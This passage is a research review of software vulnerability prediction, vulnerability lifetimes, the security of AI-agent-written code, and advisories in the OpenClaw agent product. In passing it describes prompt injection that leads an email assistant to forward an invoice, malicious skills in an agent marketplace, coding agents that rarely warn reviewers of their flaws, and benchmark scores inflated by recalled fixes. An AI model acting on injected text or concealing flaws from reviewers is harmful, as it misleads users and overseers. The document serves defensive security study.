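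A fair comparison would rank the components of one product by churn and by exposure, then count how many vulnerabilities reviewers would find by reading the same number of lines from the top of each list. Both rankings would use only data from before the vulnerabilities were discovered. Ideally, testers would also spend equal time on exposed and unexposed code, because otherwise the results would partly reflect where they chose to look. To see whether churn helps predict vulnerabilities once exposure is known, researchers would compare heavily edited code with stable code of similar size, both within the attack surface and outside it.

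Theisen and colleagues trained vulnerability models, which included churn among their measures, only on code in the attack surface. For source files, precision rose from 50% to 69% and recall from 2% to 5%. For binaries, precision stayed at 50% and recall rose from 7% to 10%. This fits the idea that exposure and the older measures contain different information, but the models missed at least 90% of the vulnerable components, so they are a weak basis for any conclusion.

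The crash method would also work poorly for the email assistant. If someone uses a web page to trick the assistant into forwarding an invoice, no program crashes, so no stack trace records the path from the page to the mail tool. The developers would need another record of what outsiders can reach, such as a log of the tools the assistant used after reading outside text.

### Past bugs, new features and past vulnerabilities

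Teams usually know which parts of their product have caused trouble before. Camilo and colleagues studied how much this knowledge helps find vulnerabilities in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. For five releases about a year apart, they compared each file's issue tracker entries from the year before the release with its vulnerabilities in the year after. The data contained 703 vulnerabilities and 374,686 tracker entries, which included feature requests and other tasks as well as bugs.

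Files that became vulnerable had only slightly more past bugs than the others, and the bug counts of the two groups overlapped by 71% to 89%, depending on the release. Past security bugs and new features were more closely linked to later vulnerabilities than crashes, compatibility problems or other ordinary bugs were. In the last of the five releases, a model based only on file length explained about 3% of the variation in which files became vulnerable. Adding the number of new features raised this to 6%, and adding past security bugs instead raised it to 9%.

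The result for new features matters here because the Windows service pack that Nagappan and Ball studied contained few of them. This result gives some support to the idea that feature work brings vulnerabilities, but the effect is weak and inconsistent. Knowing about new features didn't improve the model at all in one of the five releases. When the researchers used one release to predict the next, adding this information changed the AUC by between −1 and +2 percentage points. The model also left out churn, so the number of features may partly reflect how much code programmers changed.

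Camilo and colleagues then imagined an audit in which reviewers had time for only 20 files. If the reviewers chose the files with the most bugs per line, they would find at most 1.4% of the vulnerabilities. The best possible 20 files would contain 12% on average. None of the 20 files with the most vulnerabilities per line was among the 20 with the most bugs per line.

The lack of overlap is less surprising given that the releases had between 2,276 and 8,451 files in the analysis. Ranking by density also pushes very short files to the top, because a single flaw is enough to give them a high score. Longer lists do better, and in the second release the buggiest 30% of files contained 60% of the later vulnerabilities. Past bugs are therefore a poor way to choose 20 files, but they can help a team narrow its search to about a third of the files.

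Past vulnerabilities are a better guide, although the Mozilla study can seem to show the opposite. By January 2007, 424 of Mozilla's 10,452 components had received a security fix. Of these, 292 had appeared in one advisory and 132 in more than one. Neuhaus and colleagues concluded that a component with one past vulnerability was generally unlikely to have another, contrary to what they called security folklore.

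Their own follow-up data suggest the opposite. Over the next seven months, developers made security repairs to 149 components. These included 81 of the 424 components with a past vulnerability, or 19%, and 68 of the roughly 10,000 without one, or 0.7%. A component with a past vulnerability was therefore about 28 times as likely to need a repair. Most components with a past vulnerability still needed no repair in that period, and a team that watched only those components would have missed 46% of the newly repaired ones.

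This pattern could arise because the code does risky work, such as running scripts from websites, or because people examined it more closely after the first flaw. A faulty repair could also produce it, and in that case a recent change would clearly have caused the vulnerability.

Shimmi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes*, looked for faulty security repairs in ImageMagick, an image-processing program. They traced later changes to the lines each repair had touched, then used a language model and manual review to decide whether those changes fixed a vulnerability the repair had created. They found 81 pairs of a faulty repair and its later fix. In one, a developer tried to stop the program from writing beyond the end of a block of memory by making the block one entry larger, but it was still too small for some images. The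 resulting vulnerability remained for 313 days, through 1,094 further changes and six releases.

These cases show that even a small edit meant to improve security can introduce a vulnerability. They don't show how often this happens in other software, or how to spot a bad repair in advance. Shimmi and colleagues tracked the project's backlog of open issues before and after only four of the repairs, and it grew after some and shrank after others.

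## Code age and how long vulnerabilities last

The vulnerability that a faulty repair created in ImageMagick lasted 313 days, less than most vulnerabilities last in large open-source programs. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) measured vulnerability lifetime, the time between the code change that introduced a vulnerability and the change that fixed it. The study linked 5,914 CVEs (numbered entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities) to their fixes in 11 programs written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox and Chromium, and obtained lifetimes for 5,436 of the CVEs.

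The original mistake is harder to date than its fix. Security teams and other researchers had already traced 1,171 of the vulnerabilities to their origins. For the rest, Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated the date from when programmers had last changed the lines that the fix removed and the lines next to those it added. They averaged these dates, giving more weight to changes that accounted for more of the lines. If three of the lines dated from January 2020 and one from January 2024, the estimated date would be January 2021.

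On the vulnerabilities with known origins, this method overestimated the mean lifetime by 117 days. Individual estimates were often wrong by years, with a standard deviation of 932 days, so the researchers relied only on averages over at least 20 vulnerabilities. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days, or about four years. It was about two years in Chromium, seven in the encryption library OpenSSL and almost nine in the network monitor Tcpdump.

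### The half-life of a vulnerability

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, the pattern of radioactive decay. Each remaining flaw has the same chance of being fixed in the next month, however long it has already survived. If m is the mean lifetime, then:

share of flaws found and fixed by time t = 1 − e^(−t/m)

With a mean lifetime of four years, half the flaws are gone after 4 × ln 2 = 2.8 years. The share found in the first six months is 1 − e^(−0.5/4), or about 12%.

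| Mean lifetime | Half-life | Found in 6 months | Found in 1 year | Found in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (roughly Chromium) | 1.4 years | 22% | 39% | 92% |
| 4 years (roughly all CVEs) | 2.8 years | 12% | 22% | 71% |
| 7 years (roughly OpenSSL) | 4.9 years | 7% | 13% | 51% |

The formula fit the real data well up to about 5,000 days. By day 188, developers had fixed 10% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 11.7% under the formula. But the data include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found. If others are never found, the true share found in six months is lower.

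### An agent codebase under a year old

These figures suggest that most flaws in a product as young as OpenClaw are still undiscovered. Suppose the developers of the email assistant add flaws at a steady rate for a year. At the end of the year, the average flaw is six months old. If the mean lifetime of a flaw is four years, people have found about 12% of them, so thirty known vulnerabilities would imply about 230 unknown ones. If the mean is two years, thirty known vulnerabilities would imply about 110 unknown ones.

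A young product's advisory count can also be expected to rise. If vulnerabilities last four years on average, discoveries per month would nearly double between the sixth month and the twelfth, even if the developers' work got no worse, because the number of undiscovered flaws would still be growing.

Early data can mislead in the opposite direction, by making flaws' lifetimes look too short. No flaw in a one-year-old product can have lasted more than a year, and those found so far would have lasted about four months on average even if the true mean were four years. A team with only the four-month figure might wrongly conclude that it finds flaws quickly.

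Code age is also little help in ranking the components of such a product. With an average flaw lifetime of four years, year-old code would still have 78% of its original flaws, and month-old code 98%. That difference is much smaller than the almost thirtyfold difference between new makefiles and new XML files at AT&T.

All these calculations use vulnerability lifetimes from mature C and C++ programs. The mean lifetime could be much shorter in an agent product that many people scan with AI tools, or longer in a connector that nobody examines.

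### Lifetimes and flaws per line

The number of flaws per line in old code depends on how many it started with as well as how long flaws take to find, so exponential lifetimes alone don't show that old code is safer per line. Suppose an old module started with 8 flaws per 10,000 lines, and flaws have a mean lifetime of four years. After four years, about 3 flaws per 10,000 lines remain. A new module written with only 2 flaws per 10,000 lines is safer on its first day than the old module is now, although both lose flaws at the same rate.

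Alexopoulos and colleagues have some direct evidence for the second claim. For four projects (Firefox, Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server), they plotted the age of the vulnerable code that developers fixed each year and the age of the code in general. The vulnerable code was younger in all four, whereas the two ages would be about the same if flaws were spread evenly over all lines. In Chromium the gap widened over time, which the researchers interpret as a sign that some parts of the code had matured and no longer produced vulnerabilities.

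They acknowledge another explanation, that the oldest code has few known flaws because nobody is looking there. They doubt this because they see no reason why vulnerability hunters would treat old code very differently from even older code. Their reasoning is plausible, but they had no measure of search effort to test it.

### Android

In 2024, Google used the idea of decaying vulnerabilities to explain why memory-safety errors were causing a smaller share of the vulnerabilities in its Android operating system. These errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, caused 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Around 2019, the Android team had begun to write more new code in languages that prevent most such errors, such as Rust, but it left most of the old C and C++ code in place.

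Google's explanation is that the new code added few memory-safety flaws while developers kept finding and fixing those in the old code. Its engineers simulated a codebase that doubles in size every six years and takes ten years to switch languages, with vulnerabilities lasting two and a half years on average. Memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply in the simulation, even though the amount of unsafe code was still growing.

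The same post estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The estimate is calculated from mean vulnerability lifetimes. A mean of 1,501 days (4.1 years) gives e^(5/4.1), or 3.4, and a mean of two and a half years gives e^(5/2.5), or 7.4. The calculation assumes that old and new code started with the same density of flaws and that people eventually find every flaw. If half of all flaws were never found, five-year-old code would have only 1.5 to 1.8 times fewer. Google also cites an earlier observation that Android's memory-safety bugs became less dense as code aged, but that observation also covers only the bugs people found.

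The post also says the lifetime study shows that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code. That claim is too strong if "recent" means months, because the median vulnerability in the study was almost three years old when developers fixed it.

Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that memory-safety vulnerabilities fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025. Developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and they fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The Rust code is younger, so people have had less time to find its flaws, but this can't explain such a large gap. Even if developers had found only one in ten of the Rust code's memory-safety vulnerabilities, the C and C++ code would still have about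 500 times as many per line.

Over the same period, Google's developers also added less new C++ each year and worked on making the existing unsafe code safer. Google suggests these changes may be why the real decline was steeper than the simulated one. The figures therefore don't show how much of the decline came from ageing alone. The newest part of Android had almost no memory errors, so new code need not be the riskiest. Agent products written in Python or JavaScript already avoid most memory errors, but programmers can forget a permission check in any language.

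### Old code in OpenBSD

Following code that nobody edits is a more direct test of ageing. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) did this for the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years and 15 versions. They called code "foundational" if it predated the first version they studied and had not changed since. Foundational code made up 61% of the lines in the latest version, and 62% of the reported vulnerabilities had been present since the first version.

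These figures suggest that old code had no advantage per line, but they don't adjust for how long each line was present. The foundational code was there for the whole period, while the newer lines were added during it. If they were added at a steady rate, they were present for half the period on average, so people reported about twice as many vulnerabilities per line per year in the newer code. This rough estimate doesn't account for any extra attention the new code received.

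Ozment and Schechter also found strong statistical evidence that vulnerability reports declined over time. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They concluded that both programs became less vulnerable with time, but today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. This fits the idea that old code improves because people repair it.

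The improvement may not appear everywhere. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a program at a constant rate for long periods. That could happen if the program had so many flaws that repairs hardly reduced the total, or if people searched harder as flaws became scarcer. OpenBSD may also be unusual, because its developers audited the code for years. An old connector that nobody has reviewed since its release would not get the same benefit.

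### Flaws that build up over several changes

Giving each vulnerability a single age is a simplification. Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 open-source projects to the changes that contributed to them. About 61% involved more than one change, and in those cases an average of four years passed between the first and the last. Almost half of the affected files already contained part of the problem when they were created.

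Suppose a programmer wrote an assistant's mail-sending function in 2022 and did not restrict who could receive messages. This was harmless while only the user could trigger the function. In 2026 a colleague connects it to the browser tool, so text from a webpage can now determine the recipient. The flaw is four years old if we count from the first change that contributed to it, but new if we count from the last. Alexopoulos and colleagues count from the first change, and Iannone and colleagues count from the last. This is probably one reason Iannone and colleagues report a shorter mean lifetime of 948 days, with a median of 511.

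If most vulnerabilities develop in this way, reviewers who read only new lines will miss the part of the flaw that is in older code. Recent changes still matter because the last edit makes the flaw exploitable. However, the 61% is probably too high. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the links between changes and vulnerabilities and found that only 68% were correct. Many fixes also contained unrelated edits, which caused the tracing method to link vulnerabilities to changes that had not contributed to them.

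Iannone and colleagues also report that 84% of the changes that contributed to vulnerabilities came more than a year after the project began. Long-lived projects make most of their changes after the first year, so most of the harmful ones will fall there too, and the figure doesn't show that young projects are safe.

In the Linux kernel, large additions seem to be an important source of vulnerabilities. Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,464 CVEs in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* and found that the changes that introduced them added 575 lines on average, while the fixes added 9. They inspected 23 of the larger changes by hand, and nearly all were either complete new features, such as drivers, or extensive reorganisations of existing code. One added a file system of more than 24,000 lines. Kernel maintainers often combine many small edits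 into one before accepting them, so some of these large changes may have been built up gradually.

More than 89% of the kernel fixes came over a year after the flaw appeared, and the median delay was 5.4 years. In these figures, a flaw counts once for each supported kernel version it affects.

### AI systems and old flaws

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) compared public vulnerability records from July to October 2026 with those from 2025. Wherever they could date the code, the 2026 records contained 6 to 11 times as many severe flaws at least ten years old per month. Some AI systems can find such flaws without human help. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found vulnerabilities in code that experts and automated testing tools had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

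The records do not show how much of the increase is due to AI. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the records in each quarter of 2026 name an AI system as the finder, but the true share is probably higher because most records name no tool. Outside the Linux kernel, Lbath and colleagues could determine the age of the flaw for only 2% to 3% of records.

Much of the increase in old, severe flaws is compatible with exponentially distributed lifetimes. With a mean of 1,501 days, about 9% of vulnerabilities should last more than ten years, so old flaws should not be rare. If people search twice as hard everywhere, they will at first find twice as many flaws of every age. Lbath and colleagues found that most of the rise in old, severe flaws followed the rise in all vulnerability records, which more than doubled from the first ten months of 2025 to the same months of 2026.

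Old flaws also became a larger share of the dated records, by 6 to 9 percentage points, which a general rise in searching does not explain. Earlier searches may have neglected old code or used methods that could not find the flaws left in it. If so, earlier estimates of the density of flaws in old code were too low, including any based on how long past flaws lasted, such as Google's. The change might also partly reflect which records happened to contain dates.

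Some people were still looking for flaws in such code before AI systems arrived. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe how a researcher used fuzzing to find a batch of flaws in Linux's USB code in 2017 and a second batch in 2019. Another team then found more with a different fuzzing technique. Code can therefore look clean because people have exhausted one search method, and a new method may reveal flaws that were there all along.

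The 2026 finds therefore weaken the belief that old, well-tested code is nearly free of vulnerabilities, but they do not show that it has as many flaws per line as new code. For example, if an AI system searched 900,000 old lines and 100,000 new ones equally hard and found 90 flaws in the old code and 30 in the new, three-quarters of the flaws would be in old code, but the new code would have three times as many per line. The public records do not include the number of lines of each age or the effort spent searching them, so they cannot be used to compare the two rates.

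Agent products also contain old code. An assistant's browser tool may be a month old, but it probably relies on a browser engine and libraries that have been in development for decades. Once the assistant can open any webpage, an attacker may be able to reach flaws in that older code too.

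## Does faster, AI-assisted coding add flaws?

The studies of change history can't show that faster development causes flaws, because they compare code that programmers edited for many different reasons. AI coding agents make better tests of this possible, because researchers can compare projects that adopted agents with similar projects that did not, and can also give an agent the same task under different conditions.

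The number of flaws a team releases depends on how much code it writes, how many flaws each line contains, and how many of those flaws reviewers miss:

flaws released = lines written × flaws per line × share of flaws that reviewers miss

Coding agents can change how much code is written, how many flaws it has per line, and what share of those flaws reviewers catch. Suppose the developers of the email assistant start using coding agents and triple their output. The new code has fewer flaws per line, but the reviewers have no more time than before, so they catch a smaller share of the flaws.

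| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lines written per month | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines written | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Flaws written | 10 | 18 |
| Share that reviewers miss | 50% | 75% |
| Flaws released | 5 | 13.5 |
| Flaws per 1,000 lines released | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The released code has slightly fewer flaws per line, but the product gains 2.7 times as many flaws each month. If reviewers still caught half, the monthly total would be 9. To get back to 5, an extra automated check would have to catch 63% of the flaws that reviewers now miss.

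In real applications, too, vulnerability totals and density can move in opposite directions. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 public web applications that coding agents had written almost entirely. AI auditors searched the code, and two of the researchers checked the remaining candidates, which left 1,186 vulnerabilities. Applications of up to 5,000 lines had 2.1 vulnerabilities on average, or 0.85 per 1,000 lines. Those of more than 20,000 lines had 12.4, but only 0.22 per 1,000 lines. The measured density may be lower in large applications partly because the AI auditors searched them less thoroughly. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) warns that density can mislead when AI tools change a program's size, and recommends reporting raw counts too.

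### Projects that adopted coding agents

The main adoption study, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), examines Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. It compares changes in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with changes in 1,380 matched projects that had not adopted it but had the same main language and similar earlier activity. For example, if warnings rose by 50% in the adopting projects and 15% in the others, the estimated effect would be 1.5/1.15, or an increase of about 30%.

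That was the estimated effect on warnings from static analysis, which scans code without running it. Code complexity rose by 42%. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where Cursor users made at least 80% of the commits (recorded sets of changes), which makes it more likely that Cursor caused the increases.

However, the warnings covered reliability and maintainability as well as security, and some were probably false alarms. Automated pattern matching can produce many of these. In *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), an early detector for path traversal also matched ordinary import statements, which inflated the count for that flaw about 150-fold until the researchers fixed the detector.

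He and colleagues also tried to separate the amount of code from its quality. In a second model, which accounted for growth in the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings (about −1%, with a margin of error of roughly 6 points), though complexity still rose by 9%. They conclude that agents let projects produce more code, and more warnings with it, without necessarily making the code worse than that of other projects growing at the same speed. But the first model also adjusted for codebase size and still found a 30% rise in warnings, which weakens this conclusion.

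*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) used similar methods to study agents that submit whole changes for approval. In 401 projects with no visible earlier use of AI editors, developers added 77% more lines per month after adopting agents, while warnings rose by 18% and complexity by 35%. In 117 projects that already used an AI editor, added lines did not rise significantly, but complexity rose by 43%. The agents may have written more complex code, but complexity in these projects was already unusually high two months before adoption. In any case, complexity was a poor guide to vulnerable files in the Linux kernel.

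Projects that gave their agents written guidance seemed to do better. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same data, comparing projects that stored files such as coding rules for AI tools with projects that didn't. Among projects new to AI tools, warnings rose by 14% in those with such files and 24% in those without. However, teams that write such rules may be more careful in general, and the standard errors suggest that a difference this large could easily arise by chance.

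Some evidence also suggests that agents do no harm. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human commits. AI agents' commits were also the last change to a file before a bug fix less often than expected by chance.

Both results are weak evidence about vulnerabilities. The last change to a file may not have caused the bug, and developers usually revert a change because something visibly broke. Vulnerabilities also tend to last for years, so developers would have fixed few of those that agents added in the previous year or two. The human group probably also contains some agent work, which would tend to hide any real difference. *Agent or Human?* (2026) advises treating a "human" label as meaning only that no recognised signs of an agent were found.

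### Security tests of agent-written code

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on 186 tasks. For each task, the researchers removed a working feature from an existing Python project, asked the agent to write it again, and tested the result separately for function and security. The best-performing combination of agent software and model, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 106 tasks (57%), but the code was both working and secure for only 22 (11.8%). HydroX AI, which employs one of the researchers, partly supported the work.

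Almost four in five working solutions therefore failed the security tests. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human programmers had first implemented insecurely, so the original human versions would all have failed too, and the result doesn't show that agents write worse code than people. It shows how often agents write insecure code for features where people have already done so. The rate on ordinary features could be much lower.

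Security vendors have run several similar tests. Their results are useful, though these companies sell products for the problem they measure.

| Vendor | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Endor Labs, *Is AI Coding Safe?* | Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, extended to 200 tasks, with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 | 62.6% working, 17.3% secure |
| Veracode, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* | 80 coding tasks, 11 new models | Best model passed 68%; the average for over 100 models across four years was 56% |
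| DryRun Security | Three agents building two applications through 30 sets of changes | 26 of the 30 contained a vulnerability |

The DryRun figures come from Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*. DryRun scanned the code with its own product, and the article includes no comparison with human programmers. The headline count of 143 issues overstates how much worse the applications became, since the six final versions had 53 issues in total, up from 27 in the starting versions.

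Endor Labs' score suggests modest progress since Claude 4 Sonnet, with the share of working solutions that are secure rising from about 21% to 28%. However, *Recall, Not Reasoning*, an Endor Labs article (Compagna, 2026), reports that some newer models' scores on such benchmarks were inflated because agents had recalled the published fixes or found them in the project files.

Training aimed at security helps, at least on some tasks. Wang, Peng and colleagues (*SecureVibe*, 2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 35B, to plan for security risks and write tests for them. When it built web applications from scratch, the share of attempts that both worked and were secure rose from 18% to 34%. Part of this gain came from more applications working at all. Among working applications, the secure share rose from 55% to 67%. When the model added features to existing projects, which is closer to how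 a company extends an agent product, the share that both worked and were secure rose only from 13% to 15%.

### New code that copies old flaws

The surrounding code can strongly affect whether an agent introduces a flaw. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues removed code from real C and C++ projects at the site of a known memory error and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence of cause than the adoption studies.

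All five models did worse when the similar code was unsafe, by an average of 35 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 91 of 100 attempts compiled and withstood the known attack when the similar code was safe, but only 42 did when it was unsafe. Adding a sentence about following good security practice to the prompt raised these figures to 100 and 68. A recent model can therefore avoid this kind of flaw reliably under good conditions, although each task tested for only one known flaw.

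The effect was much smaller when agents built a new web application next to unrelated ones. The share of new applications that both worked and were secure was 3.4 percentage points lower with insecure neighbours than with none, and 4.4 points higher with secure neighbours.

In the email assistant, if a coding agent models a new Slack connector on the old calendar connector, and the calendar connector lacks a permission check, the agent may leave out the same check. A ranking by churn would correctly direct reviewers to the Slack connector, but they would also need to fix the calendar connector, or the next connector could have the same flaw.

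### Less human attention for each change

The effect on human attention is the least measured of the three. None of the adoption studies recorded how long people spent reviewing each change. If code output grows faster than review time, reviewers have less time for each line, but the studies don't show how many more flaws they miss as a result.

Sun and colleagues found that agents rarely warn reviewers about flaws in their code. Depending on the model, the agent's final message raised the possibility of the target flaw in only 0% to 12% of vulnerable solutions. But when asked to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, three of the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases.

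This suggests that an automatic review step could make up for some of the lost human attention. In the example above, a second check had to catch 63% of what reviewers missed, so a 70% detection rate would be enough. But the 70% comes from simple memory errors in code already known to be vulnerable. Sun and colleagues didn't ask the agents to review secure code, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms developers would have to read. The flaws that people miss may also be harder for an agent to find.

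Even a careful reviewer may find some flaws hard to see in a code change. Deng and colleagues traced 110 of their 1,186 vulnerabilities to security measures that the coding agent had applied in some places but not others. In one application, the agent added a key check for a new group of web addresses but left 11 older ones unprotected. The new lines were correct, and the flaw was in code the change had not touched.

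### How far this applies to agent products

None of these studies reports separate results for the code of agent products. The Cursor projects resemble agent products in some ways, since about two thirds were written mainly in TypeScript, Python or JavaScript and half were less than 18 months old. But they were small, with a median of three contributors, and a company with paid reviewers might catch more mistakes.

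The effect of volume probably carries over best to agent products. If developers write three times as much code and neither the flaw rate nor the quality of review improves, they will release about three times as many flaws. The flaw rates from security tests carry over less well because they depend on the tasks. Zhao and colleagues' tasks were all security-sensitive, whereas much of an agent product is settings screens and other code where a mistake may not give an outsider any new power.

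The types of flaw are relevant to agent products, though. Access control, injection (where untrusted input runs as a command) and authentication flaws accounted for 60% of the vulnerabilities that Deng and colleagues found. Agent products need the same protections when a chat message arrives or the model requests a tool, and a missing check can do more damage there.

The tests also cover only flaws in code, so they leave out changes that developers make through new skills or a different model.

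## The OpenClaw advisories: which parts failed, and what the counts measure

OpenClaw is a good test of whether the bug-and-change rule applies to agents, because its code, change history and hundreds of its advisories are public. It also grew unusually fast. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it on November 24, 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version as a macOS program that took instructions over WhatsApp and had no plugins. In late January 2026, after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot. Two days later he renamed it OpenClaw. The new version added skills, a skill marketplace called ClawHub, and support for more models and messaging services. By late April the project had more than 1,800 contributors.

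Developers made 2,151 commits in December 2025, 16,832 in May 2026 and 7,124 in June, according to *After the Party* (2026). Outsiders proposed changes faster than anyone could read them. In *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, Bathija (2026) counted two pull requests (proposed changes) a week in December and 3,400 a week in February. One contributor sent 106 in a day, a median of three seconds apart. The share that maintainers accepted fell from about 48% to under 9.3%, but that could still mean about 300 accepted changes a week. Bathija works for Greptile, which sells automated code review and reviews OpenClaw's pull requests.

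Maintainers accepted 35% of the requests that restructured existing code but only 9% of those that added features. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), they say they use AI tools to review AI-written changes and often correct the submitted code themselves.

OpenClaw has many vulnerabilities, as we would expect if rapid change produces them in agents. It is harder to tell whether they are in the parts that changed most.

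### Ten parts of one product

Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 470 advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026 by the part of OpenClaw where the vulnerable operation occurs. They had also sorted the first 190 in February.

| Part of OpenClaw | What it does | February | April | Share of the 280 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | authenticates connections and routes messages | 40 | 121 | 29% |
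| Channel input | receives messages from 15 services, such as Slack | 35 | 119 | 30% |
| Command policy | decides which shell commands may run | 46 | 77 | 11% |
| Tool dispatch | carries out the model's tool calls | 40 | 69 | 10% |
| Container boundary | confines the agent's actions to a sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8% |
| Plugins and skills | installs and loads extensions | 7 | 28 | 8% |
| Context window | holds the text that the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2% |
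| Three others | host system, model interface, links between agents | 0 | 6 | 2% |

The gateway and channel input make up just over half of the April total. The gateway also has the most advisories rated critical or high, with 7 critical and 47 high, or 45% of its total. The container boundary has a third as many advisories (39), but a similar share of them (16) are critical or high.

The command policy fell from first in the ranking in February to third in April. A team that used the February ranking to plan its testing in March would have started with the command policy, which then produced fewer than half as many new advisories as either the gateway or channel input. The counts don't show whether this happened because developers repaired the policy's worst flaws, because new code added flaws elsewhere, or because researchers started examining other parts.

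The counts also don't measure defect density, because the analysis gives no line counts for the ten parts. The ranking depends on how one divides the product. Channel input includes adapters for 15 messaging services, which average about eight advisories each. If Suwansathit and colleagues had listed each adapter separately, channel input would not have ranked first.

### Fifteen adapters and their identity checks

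An OpenClaw user can list the people who may give the agent instructions, and each messaging adapter has to check whether a sender is on that list. Of the 35 channel advisories in the February snapshot, 13 concerned this check. The adapters matched senders by names that people can change, although the messaging services also supply permanent account identifiers. Another 10 concerned adapters that did not properly verify that an incoming message came from the messaging service. The remaining 12 involved leaked credentials or unsafe content that reached the agent.

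The adapters had no shared identity check. Their programmers worked separately, each following the conventions of a different messaging service, and many made the same mistake. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function, reviewed once, would have prevented all 13 identity flaws.

Ordinary testing did not expose the flaw because the programmers had intended the behaviour. One automated test confirmed that the Telegram adapter accepted messages from a sender identified by username. When developers fixed the flaw, they reversed the test so that it now confirms that the adapter blocks such messages. This is an example of what Camilo and colleagues call too much functionality.

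Repeated design best explains this cluster. The mistakes were vulnerabilities because the adapters are exposed to strangers' messages. Change also contributes, because someone had to add each adapter. flyingpenguin's *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026), a scathing blog post that analyses 119 advisories, finds that those from February were mostly problems such as command injection, which a single fix could end. The April advisories mostly involved authorization checks that programmers had written by hand for each new integration. The post concludes that the number of bugs rises with the number of integrations.

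If that is right, lines of code are a poor measure of change for this kind of flaw. An adapter of 500 lines and one of 5,000 lines each need an identity check, so each gives a programmer one chance to get it wrong, but a churn ranking would put the larger adapter far ahead. But the 119 advisories are only a fraction of those OpenClaw had published by then, so part of the shift may come from which ones the post covered.

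### Other clusters

The command policy lets some shell commands run without asking the user. It classified commands as safe or unsafe based on their text, but the shell could interpret that text in ways the programmers had not anticipated. Suwansathit and colleagues trace several flaws, reported and repaired separately, to this one design decision. If developers keep the design and repair only individual cases, more such flaws can appear even without new features.

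Recent changes therefore explain little about the flaws in the command policy. A churn ranking could give the opposite impression, because repairing code that was already flawed raises its churn, as with the Windows service pack.

Exposure combined with privilege fits the gateway best, because outside messages pass through it and whoever controls it can reach every other part. The vulnerabilities in three of the February advisories, each rated moderate or high, together gave an attacker a route from a tool call to full control of the computer, but in an advisory count they appear as three medium-sized problems. Programmers probably also edit the gateway often, because new adapters and tools have to connect to it, so churn remains a possible cause of its high count.

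The February snapshot included 57 advisories about tools and the sandbox. Of these, 30 concerned files and processes, 17 the sandbox and 10 the browser. Six of the 10 browser flaws were high-severity. Suwansathit and colleagues find that programmers made the same error in all three areas, assuming that only the operator could supply the inputs. That assumption fails when the inputs include a stranger's text, so exposure again explains the flaws better than the age of the code does.

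The low count for plugins and skills is a poor measure of the danger they pose. Li and colleagues describe an audit by the firm Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub. Attackers wrote these skills deliberately, so most would never appear in an advisory about a flaw in OpenClaw's own code.

The context window accounts for only 2.3% of the advisories. Using different categories, flyingpenguin also found that just 3 of the 119 advisories it classified involved the model. These are mostly cases where developers could stop outside text, such as a Slack channel's description, from entering the prompt. Developers can't patch a model's tendency to follow instructions in an email the user asked it to read, so the small number of advisories is weak evidence that prompt injection is rare.

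### Waves of searching

Advisories appeared at a very uneven rate. The last row of this table comes from Zhang and colleagues, who counted 602 published advisories by May 15.

| Period in 2026 | Advisories | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January 31 to February 16 | 73 | 4.3 |
| February 17 to 28 | 150 | 12.5 |
| March 1 to April 15 | 247 | 5.4 |
| April 16 to May 15 | 132 | 4.4 |

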